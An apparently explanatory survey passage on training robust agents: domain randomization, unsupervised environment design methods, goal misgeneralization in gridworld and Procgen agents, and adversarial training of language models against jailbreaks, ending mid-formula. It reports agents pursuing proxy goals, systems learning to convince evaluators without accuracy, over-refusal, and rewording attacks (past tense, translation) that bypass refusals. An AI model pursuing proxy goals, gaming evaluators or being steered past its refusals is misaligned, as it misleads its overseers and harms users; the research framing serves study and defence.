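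The score measures how closely the joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. A robot can follow the recorded path and still drop the battery, so the 95 percent may overstate the model's performance.

Other models show a similar but less uniform pattern. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven vision-language-action models kept on average 46 percent of their normal performance under motion blur and 70 percent under changes in object dynamics. Individual models ranged from 2 to 69 percent under motion blur. Delayed actions did about as much harm on average as blur, but much more consistently, with every model keeping between 42 and 59 percent. A developer who randomized only masses, friction and gravity would leave out both blur and delay, the more damaging changes.

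## Agents trained in generated mazes

A robot simulator mostly varies a list of numbers, such as masses and friction. A game can also vary its layout, because a program can build a new level from every random number it receives. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games, to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. (An agent is a system that acts according to a policy.)

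*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test, in which an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps in easy mode, or on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode. It then plays levels drawn from all those the game can generate. Agents trained with PPO do significantly worse on the new levels in all 16 games. Since the same program generates both sets of levels, this drop in performance is the simulation optimization bias that Muratore and colleagues described, and more training levels should reduce it.

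Adding more random levels helps less if the program rarely generates the levels that matter. For example, a program that places blocks at random on a grid will almost never build a long corridor. Dennis and colleagues call methods that address this problem unsupervised environment design. Developers specify only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm chooses levels in response to the agent's performance. Domain randomization is the special case in which the algorithm ignores performance.

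### A designer and two agents

In the maze game that most of these studies use, the agent sees only a few squares in front of it and has to find a goal. In the usual version, it earns 1 − 0.9 · T/T_max for reaching the goal after T of the T_max steps allowed, and nothing if it runs out of time. Dennis and colleagues trained a neural network to design the mazes by placing the agent, the goal and then one block after another.

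Plain worst-case training rewards the designer for lowering the agent's return. The surest way to do that is to wall off the goal, but the agent learns nothing from a maze it cannot solve. Agents trained this way and agents trained on random mazes learned to solve mazes of about the same complexity. Using a population of designers and agents did not help.

The team's own method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist. It trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, which is the agent the developers want to use. Each round has four steps:

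1. The designer builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the designer and the antagonist to increase this estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it.

In an unsolvable maze, both agents score zero, so the estimate is zero. If the protagonist fails, the estimate is 0.91 when the antagonist reaches the goal in 25 of 250 steps, but only 0.28 when the antagonist needs 200. The designer therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the designer has to build harder ones.

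Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches a point where the protagonist cannot lower its regret and the designer and antagonist cannot jointly raise it. However, nothing ensures that training the three networks together will reach that point. The guarantee has also interested researchers who want to stop agents from learning the wrong goal.

The team then tested the agents in mazes drawn by hand, running 50 trials per method in each maze. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 percent of trials, agents from plain worst-case training in 10 percent, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In another difficult maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 percent, in the same order. On a simulated hopper, where the adversary twisted the robot's joints, plain worst-case training worked only while the twisting force was limited. Once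 the adversary was as strong as the robot, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without such a limit.

### Replaying and editing random levels

A designer network is hard to train because it gets feedback on its choices only after the whole maze is finished. It also tends to keep building similar mazes. Prioritized level replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, generates levels at random instead of using a designer. It scores each level based on how the agent performs on it and stores the highest-scoring ones. The agent plays new levels in some rounds and replays stored ones in others.

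One common rule makes the chance of replaying a level inversely proportional to its rank. With three stored levels, the chances would be 55, 27 and 18 percent. The algorithm also gives extra weight to levels it has not used for a long time, so that their scores stay current and the agent does not forget them.

The scores are estimates of regret. Two are common, and both use a network that predicts the return still to come:

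- **Positive value loss** measures how far the agent's results exceeded the prediction, averaged over the episode. Results below the prediction count as zero.
- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the predicted return, again averaged over the episode.

In ordinary PLR, the agent learns from both new and replayed levels. The robust variant only scores new levels, so the agent learns only from levels the algorithm has selected for replay. ACCEL, which followed in 2022, also edits high-scoring levels. It adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, then scores the result and stores it if the score is high enough. Starting from empty rooms, it can build complicated mazes over many rounds of edits.

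In recent comparisons, these methods lead domain randomization by less than PAIRED did in 2020. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested agents in eight hand-drawn mazes. Agents trained with domain randomization solved 76 percent, those trained with PLR 75 or 83 percent depending on the regret estimate, and those trained with ACCEL 86 or 87 percent. PAIRED did about as well as randomization. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested agents in twelve mazes. Agents trained with randomization solved 60 percent, those trained with ordinary PLR 70 percent, and those trained with robust PLR or ACCEL 65 percent.

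The lead shrank partly because domain randomization did much better than before. Agents trained with it solved a labyrinth in 51 percent of trials in one of these studies and 68 percent in the other, compared with none in 2020. The studies used different training settings, so the cause is unclear.

The 68 percent is also an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 44 points. Because success rates must fall between 0 and 100 percent, a spread this large means that some runs produced agents that nearly always solved the labyrinth and others produced agents that almost never did. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how any one agent will perform.

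### Whether the estimates measure regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined what PLR and ACCEL actually select. Their main test was JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots use a laser scanner to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly by how often a trained agent solved them, from never to always, and computed both regret estimates for each level.

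Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. Positive value loss was only weakly related to how much the agent could still learn from a level, and it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the prediction network causes these problems. Both estimates depend on the network's prediction of the robot's return, which cannot be accurate when the robot sees little of its surroundings.

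As a result, the agents spent much of their training on levels they could already solve. Their average success rate on stored levels was about 85 percent with PLR and 94 to 97 percent with ACCEL.

The comparison with randomization was unusually fair because the team tuned the learning algorithm for randomization, then used the same settings for every method. With four robots in JaxNav, none of the existing methods for choosing levels outperformed randomization. With one robot, all methods had similar average success on random levels.

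Rutherford and colleagues proposed scoring levels by learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability p, its learnability is p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room the agent has to improve. The table compares learnability with the true regret on a level that a perfect policy would always solve.

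| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | True regret 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The two scores differ most at p = 0. A solvable level on which the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but zero learnability. Selecting levels by learnability therefore excludes the policy's very worst levels until the agent has learned enough elsewhere to solve them occasionally. But it also excludes unsolvable levels without anyone having to identify them.

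The resulting method, sampling for learnability, tests the agent in the maze game on 25,000 random mazes after every 100 updates and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from these and half from new random mazes. The extra tests add little time because they run in parallel and involve no learning. In JaxNav with one robot, training took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for randomization and 84 for robust PLR.

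Leaving out levels the agent always failed or always solved mattered more than the exact scoring formula. When the team gave every remaining level the same score, performance fell but still exceeded that of the regret-based methods in both games they tested.

The JaxNav experiments also tested whether true regret would work. One method was given only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. This score is close to true regret, and the method performed as well as sampling for learnability. When unsolvable levels were included, the same score performed poorly because it favored them. This is good evidence that the faults lay in the regret estimates rather than in the idea of training on high-regret levels.

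### Testing on each policy's worst levels

Tests on a few hand-drawn mazes cannot show whether a method protects against the worst case. Rutherford and colleagues therefore devised a test based on conditional value at risk, with the following steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure each can be solved.
2. Run the policy ten times on every level.
3. Select the α percent of levels with the lowest success rates.
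4. Run the policy on those levels again and report the average success rate.

The repeat in step 4 is necessary because some levels look bad only because of bad luck in the first ten runs. Each policy is tested on its own worst levels, so a method cannot do well just by avoiding its rivals' weaknesses.

Sampling for learnability did best over a wide range of α in JaxNav with one robot, although the methods were almost equal at α = 100, the ordinary average. In the maze game, most methods performed similarly in the hand-drawn mazes but differed on the worst-level test. With at most 30 walls instead of 60, few of the levels were difficult, and all methods, including random selection, did about equally well even on their worst levels.

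The 10,000 levels still come from the random generator, so the test probably won't include a kind of maze that comes up once in a million draws.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Even exact regret can mislead a level designer. For example, two mazes may look identical from the start, but the goal is behind the left door in maze A and behind the right door in maze B, and the agent has time to open only one door. A policy made for either maze alone would always succeed in that maze. But an agent that has to handle both can do no better than pick a door at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5 on each.

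A third maze, C, looks different from A and B. The agent solves it 60 percent of the time but could learn to solve it always, so its regret is 0.4. A designer that looks for the highest regret therefore keeps presenting A and B, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The minimax regret objective allows this because the largest regret is 0.5 whether or not the agent masters C.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues identified this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). Rutherford and colleagues report that the paper showed that training on true regret can stall. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, refines the objective so that learning continues on other levels once the largest regret cannot fall further. In the example, it would look for a policy that still has a regret of 0.5 on A and B but also solves C.

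Scoring levels by learnability has the same problem. The agent's success rate on levels A and B is 0.5, so both get the maximum score of 0.25, while C gets 0.24. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, suspect that levels of this kind may exist for any scoring rule.

### Newer estimates and a locked door

Mead and colleagues made the maze game harder by adding a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can walk around the door and ignore the key. All eight test mazes require the key, so they represent a rare but important kind of maze.

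Their new estimate, maximized negative advantage, is high on levels where the agent missed an opportunity. Suppose the predicted return rises to 0.8 when the goal comes into view and drops to 0.1 after a wrong turn. The gap of 0.7 suggests that a better policy would have earned a much higher return. Positive value loss, by contrast, favors levels where the agent did better than predicted. To avoid selecting impossible levels, they set the new estimate to zero wherever the agent has never succeeded. As with learnability, solvable levels on which the agent always fails therefore also score zero.

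The same paper introduced a designer, DEGen, that builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in squares only when they come into view. This lets the algorithm reward the designer for individual choices instead of only for the finished maze. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over eight training runs. The last column is for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to marked squares.

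| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Key required | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| Sampling for learnability | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR, new estimate | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL, new estimate | 91 | 90 | 21 |
| DEGen, new estimate | 96 | 93 | 49 |

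When the key was required, PLR with either of the old estimates did much worse than randomization. A poor estimate can therefore be worse than none, apparently because it steers training away from the few mazes that need the key. PAIRED also did very badly. Mead and colleagues explain that the antagonist trains on the same mazes as the protagonist, so it has not learned to use the key either. Both agents fail in a maze that needs it, the estimated regret is close to zero, and the designer gets almost no reward for building more mazes like it.

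The ranking partly reversed in Sokoban. Most random Sokoban levels are unsolvable, since one unreachable box is enough. Maximum Monte Carlo favors levels the agent can solve, which wasted training time in JaxNav but probably helped here. Agents trained with sampling for learnability solved almost no levels, perhaps because they succeeded on too few random ones for the score to distinguish between levels. None of these methods was best in all three columns, and a developer would not have predicted the results in the last column from those in the first.

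DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the mazes. When the training mazes measured 21 by 21 squares instead of 13 by 13, it solved 80 percent of the test mazes that required a key, compared with 43 percent for PLR and 31 percent for ACCEL. All three methods used the new estimate. However, DEGen needed about 26 hours of computing in the smaller mazes, while randomization needed 12 and PLR 7. Every method trained for the same number of updates rather than the same computing time.

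### Parameter change as a signal

PACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, does not estimate regret at all. It makes a trial update to the policy on a level and measures how far the network's parameters θ move. If the update follows the gradient of the agent's objective J with step size η, then θ_new − θ_old = η∇J. For a small step, the improvement on that level is approximately

∇J · (θ_new − θ_old) = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / η,

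and PACE uses the expression on the right as the level's score. It needs no further attempts at the level. But it measures progress only on that level, and practical learning algorithms do not follow the exact gradient. A noisy update can be large without being useful. In the example of the two doors, updates on maze A would push the agent toward the left door and updates on B toward the right, so both mazes could keep scoring highly while the policy made no progress overall.

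PACE succeeded in 83 percent of attempts at the twelve hand-drawn mazes, compared with 60 percent for randomization. It also solved 72 percent of random 51-by-51 mazes, although its training mazes were only 15 by 15. The larger mazes were outside the level space but required the same skills.

The team also used Craftax, a survival game with many dungeon floors, tools and enemies. Averaged over 20 levels, the reward was 31.2 for PACE, 27.7 for randomization, 25.4 for ordinary PLR, 23.8 for robust PLR and 22.7 for ACCEL. All three older methods for choosing levels did worse than randomization.

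Yuan and colleagues chose settings such as the number of stored levels based on performance in the same mazes and Craftax levels they used for the final comparison. This probably makes PACE look better than it would on new levels. The tuning does not easily explain why the older methods did worse than randomization in Craftax, because randomization has no such settings.

A language model can also write levels. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) gave a model a description of a Craftax level that the agent solved at least half the time, along with the agent's record of successes and failures. The model proposed a variation and wrote it as a program, which could change the terrain, the agent's equipment or the rules of combat. The agent's mean return was 17 percent higher than with the best competing method, and it won some late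 fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. The agent was meant to master one known game and did at least a fifth of its training in that game, so the result is mainly evidence of better learning rather than of reliability in unfamiliar situations.

### Levels and tasks together

The agent's task stayed the same in all of these mazes. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also varied the task, with instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square." When they drew the instruction and the maze separately at random, only 2.7 percent of the combinations were solvable, since a maze might, for example, contain no ball.

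ATLAS applies robust PLR and ACCEL to combinations of a maze and an instruction, and its version of ACCEL edits both. Agents trained with domain randomization solved almost none of the test problems, while agents trained with either version of ATLAS did well. The share of stored combinations that were solvable eventually approached 100 percent in both versions. The ACCEL version did better than the robust PLR version on the problems their policies handled worst.

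The team then changed only the random generator, so that instructions referred to objects present in the maze. This raised the share of solvable combinations to 83.4 percent. Randomization now solved about 92 percent of the 150 hand-designed test problems, as many as the regret-based methods, which had improved by only 1 to 3 points. In this experiment, a simple restriction on the generator therefore helped about as much as an algorithm that selects levels by regret. Such a restriction is not always available, because checking whether a combination is solvable may be as hard as solving it.

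## When an agent learns the wrong goal

An agent may fail in an unfamiliar maze because it can't find its way around, or because it navigates well but goes to the wrong place. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A low success rate on test mazes doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

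### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the first experimental examples by modifying Procgen games. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still skillfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

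The reward was correct throughout. But on every training level, running to the right earned as much reward as seeking the coin, so training did not favor seeking the coin. Varying the enemies and obstacles more would not have helped, because only moving the coin could separate the two goals.

This differs from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI systems that learned from human feedback to be more convincing to evaluators but no more accurate. Those systems did well on the measure used to train them, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on its own reward as soon as the coin moved.

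Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. They tried this in a simple gridworld, on paths they had constructed to represent each kind of failure. The calculation gave a 99.99 percent probability that the agent was pursuing a goal for paths that led directly to the goal's old position, and 7 percent for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so researchers usually have to judge from the behavior itself.

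Better skills can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned models, one of how the world works and one of what earns reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce blunders, but if the model of reward is biased, the policy will also pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Which goal the agent learns

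A proxy goal leads to nearly the same behavior as the true goal in training but to different behavior elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues found several. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. Its training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

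Two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that predicted the return. The predicted return was highest just before the end wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot where the predicted return was highest.

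It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in small mazes, most of them on two goals in turn, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For these agents, shape generally mattered more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

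The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to fit a score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. A small model of how training changes a few underlying preferences also predicted the choices well, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. This suggests developers could learn to forecast an agent's goals from its training history. But the researchers already knew which features could matter in these mazes, and developers of more complex systems usually don't know this.

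Changing the training levels is a more direct remedy. When 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and it missed even less often when the share was larger. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region surrounding the corner. The agent still relied on location unless that region was quite large.

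### Distinguishing levels and two theorems

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when the levels that separate the two goals are rare. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level can never discourage the proxy. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a true return more than C below the best possible. If the proxy is "go to the corner," a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

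Three more quantities describe the problem:

- α is the share of distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share in deployment, which is larger.
- ε is the optimization tolerance, meaning how far from the best possible value of its objective a trained policy may end up. It is above zero in practice because training never runs forever.

Returns range from 0 to 1. By the theorem about averaging, if α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal in deployment, where its true return is more than β · C below the best.

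Suppose α is 0.001 and ε is 0.01. A policy that always goes to the corner is then optimal on 999 of every 1,000 training levels. It loses at most 1 on the remaining level, so its average loss from ignoring the true goal is at most 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance ε. If the cheese is almost always somewhere else in deployment, the same policy may lose nearly all the available reward.

By the minimax regret theorem, any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible value also comes within ε of the best true return in deployment. The corner policy's regret is close to 1 on some distinguishing levels, about a hundred times the tolerance. A regret-maximizing adversary would train the agent on those levels, however rare they are in the generator.

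Because the policy sees the whole level, including the cheese, a single policy can do the best thing on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, and therefore an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The developers don't need to know the proxy goal or the deployment mixture to get this guarantee. Conversely, a policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best possible on every mixture must have a maximum regret within 0.01 of the minimum.

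Much of the contrast between the theorems comes from using the same ε for two different quantities. Keeping regret below 0.01 on every level is much harder than keeping the average loss below 0.01. Averaging would also teach the right goal if training could find the exact optimum and every level had some chance of coming up. With α at 0.001, an average loss of 0.00001 would limit the average loss on distinguishing training levels to 0.01. In practice, the adversary helps by making failures on rare levels frequent enough to affect training.

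The theorem about averaging shows only that the objective barely penalizes the corner policy, not that training will produce it. Which nearly optimal policy emerges depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

### Cheese, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the objectives in three games based on the Langosco team's games, with mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed to teach the right goal.

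| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The team varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, and used the same generator for all three. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could, for example, move walls or the mouse, but they could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

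Each regret-based method ran with two estimators, both of which subtract the policy's latest average return on a level from a figure for the best return. The max-latest estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, while the oracle-latest estimator uses the true maximum, which a program finds by solving the level. Neither depends on the prediction network that Rutherford and colleagues blamed for poor estimates in JaxNav. However, finding the true maximum in Keys and Chests required comparing 21,600 orders of collection for each level, and in most practical tasks it can't be calculated exactly.

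When distinguishing levels were rare, agents trained with randomization did well on ordinary levels but earned high returns for the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. They had the skills to solve the mazes, so this was goal misgeneralization. The share of distinguishing levels needed in training to prevent it varied between games. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough, but two other games needed about 10 percent.

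The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels to teach the right goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the exact maximum did best, remaining highly robust in all three games even when only one generated level in 100,000 was distinguishing. ACCEL had an advantage over PLR because it could make edited copies of a rare level once it had found one, while PLR could only replay it.

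With one exception, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. But as the generator produced fewer of these levels, they made up a smaller share of those selected, and most of the regret-based methods eventually failed too.

The exception was Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Suppose an agent spends so much time collecting keys that it has never opened more than one of the three chests on a level. If it usually opens one, the estimator puts its regret near zero, although a better policy would open all three. Chests are scarce on these levels, so the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the estimator undervalues the levels that matter most. ACCEL's edits seem to have made this worse by letting it follow the bad estimates further than PLR could. Mead and colleagues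 saw a similar failure in mazes with a locked door.

### More training and a less prominent dish

The regret-based methods took almost twice as much computing time as randomization, because they also had to test levels without training on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore checked whether longer training would help randomization in Cheese on a Dish. At α = 0.001, randomization gradually stopped producing agents that chased the dish once training went beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should lower ε. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, 1,500 million steps of randomization still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

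The results also depend on the agent's input. To encourage the wrong goal, the team had encoded the dish's position six times in that input and the cheese's position only once. When both appeared once, all the methods, including randomization, were fairly robust even at small α. Extra copies of the dish's position made randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 1 percent threshold therefore applies to one encoding of the game, and a developer could not assume that it holds for another.

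A high average success rate can also hide failures in particular places. In one test, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed and put the cheese in 122 different positions. Agents trained with better methods or more distinguishing levels generally reached the cheese in more of these positions, but some still missed it in certain positions.

### Maximin and unsolvable mazes

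Maximin doesn't always offer the same protection, even though an agent that ignores the cheese has a low return as well as a high regret on distinguishing levels. It fails when some mazes are unsolvable, as it did with the locked cabinet in the earlier example, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can also fail when the best possible return on some levels is low. For example, if the best possible return on the hardest level is 0.1, a policy can satisfy maximin while earning little more than 0.1 on levels where a much higher return is possible.

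They also tried maximin in practice, by changing the adversaries in PLR and ACCEL to select levels with low returns. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80 percent of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary levels from the generator. The agents did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels. They had failed to learn the game rather than learned a wrong goal, probably because they trained mostly on levels where they never received any reward.

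### Conditions behind the guarantee

The theorem about minimax regret assumes an adversary that always finds the mixture of levels with the highest regret. If the adversary can fall short of the highest regret by up to η, the possible loss in deployment rises from ε to ε + η. For example, if ε is 0.01 and η is 0.05, the possible loss rises from 0.01 to 0.06. If the adversary never finds the distinguishing levels, η may be close to 1, and the theorem then guarantees almost nothing. Developers cannot easily measure η, because they would have to know about the levels the adversary missed.

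The theorem also assumes that the policy observes the whole level, which few robots do. If two mazes in the level space look identical, as in the earlier example of the two doors, a policy can have a regret of 0.5 on every other level too and still be optimal under minimax regret, even if one of those is a level where the agent ignores the cheese. If the agent is deployed only on levels where an agent could reach zero regret, the guaranteed limit on its loss is 0.51 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' could address this.

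The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels. Designers who rarely think about a cheese without its dish may well get the reward wrong for that case. The adversary calculates regret from the reward it is given, so it could concentrate training on the levels where that reward is wrong. Domain randomization would give those levels only their small original weight.

Even a correct bound on regret does not show whether an outcome is harmful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a policy can be far from the best and still beneficial. It proposes comparing the policy's performance with the baseline value, the value that would result if nobody deployed an agent. Suppose a policy earns 0.6 where the best possible return is 1. Its regret is 0.4 whatever the baseline, but deploying it is beneficial if the baseline is 0.3 and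 harmful if the baseline is 0.8.

One way to measure the harm of learning the wrong goal is to compare the agent's performance with a baseline and an orthogonal value, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further performance falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic the failure is. A regret limit of 0.01 is reassuring only if a loss that small on the reward scale cannot represent a disaster.

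### Levels the generator never produces

At α = 0, PLR and the main version of ACCEL had no distinguishing levels to replay or copy, so training could not favor the true goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits put the cheese anywhere, or switch at random between many keys and many chests. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels even at α = 0, with either estimator, and prevented goal misgeneralization.

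The edits succeeded because they could produce levels that the generator could not. Developers who know that the cheese may move can also change the generator, and randomization worked in these games when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one were common. An adversary helps most when the developers' tools can already produce such levels but nobody thought to make them common.

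Another experiment was closer to a truly unanticipated situation. During training, the generator placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner, while the tests placed it anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods still taught the agent to find the cheese in some cases, but randomization gave low returns whatever the size of the region. Some agents therefore pursued the cheese in positions they had not trained on, but the theorem does not guarantee this when the adversary cannot place the cheese there.

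If the intended and wrong goals call for the same behavior in every level available before deployment, the agent cannot learn to tell them apart under either objective. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) instead explores letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent must then recognize that a situation is unfamiliar, which may be difficult when, as in CoinRun, the only difference is the position of one small object.

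## Training language models to refuse harmful requests

A language model may refuse a harmful request and then comply when the user puts the same request in the past tense or in another language. Training may have taught the model a narrower rule than the developers intended, as with the mouse that kept running to the corner.

Adversarial training tries to correct this with two nested steps. The inner step searches for a change that makes a harmful answer likely. The change may be to the prompt, which is the text the model receives, or to the model's internal representation of it. The outer step adjusts the model so that it refuses anyway. In symbols, developers

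choose θ to minimize the average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where the maximum runs over all permitted changes δ.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a harmful request, y for a harmful answer to it, and L for a loss that is high when the model is likely to give that answer. The average over requests works like domain randomization, and the maximum over changes is worst-case training.

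Searching through combinations of words is slow. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, and many developers now apply the worst-case changes to those numbers instead. This lets them follow a gradient, which takes far less computation.

A model that refused every request would withstand every attack, so developers also have to check that their models still answer harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses the term over-refusal for refusals that spread from harmful prompts to harmless ones. Over-refusal is the counterpart of excessive caution in robots.

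### Injuries in generated stories

In an early attempt at the research group Redwood Research, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that read three sentences of a story and had to add another in which no character was injured (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). One language model proposed sentences, and a second, the classifier, scored each one for injury and discarded those above a threshold. The system failed if the classifier let through a sentence in which a character was injured.

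The team trained the classifier on labeled fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. First, contractors wrote misleading examples by hand. Then a language model paraphrased those examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes.

With the tool, contractors took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, up from 13 for the original. Without it, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. The remaining failures also seemed milder, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. Adversarial training did not eliminate failures, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant ones than the contractors had.

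An ordinary test did not detect the improvement. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. Much of this reliability came from a very strict threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. These rejections mattered little here, because the first model could always propose another sentence, and human raters found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

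### Coverage errors and search errors

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) divides the remaining risk into coverage error and search error. Coverage error occurs when the training requests do not represent the range of requests that people might naturally write. Search error occurs when the inner step fails to find the worst variant of a given request. The paper argues that most research has worked on search and neglected coverage.

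Training on small changes to a fixed list of harmful requests teaches a model to refuse requests similar to those on the list. A translated request may be far from all of them. This would explain why a model can withstand an elaborate optimized attack and fail on ordinary rewording. An optimized attack usually exploits peculiarities of one network and often fails on others. A harmful request reworded in the past tense is normal language, and it may get past the refusals of many models because they learned from much the same text.

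The team generated new requests with a diffusion language model to improve coverage. Most language models write from left to right, which suits them to continuing a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, including a request that could plausibly have led to a given answer. For each of about 100 harmful behaviors, the team generated 1,000 requests and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect.

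Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), then applies the usual inner and outer steps to these requests. Leaving out some weights, it minimizes

the average of max [log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ)] + λ · D,

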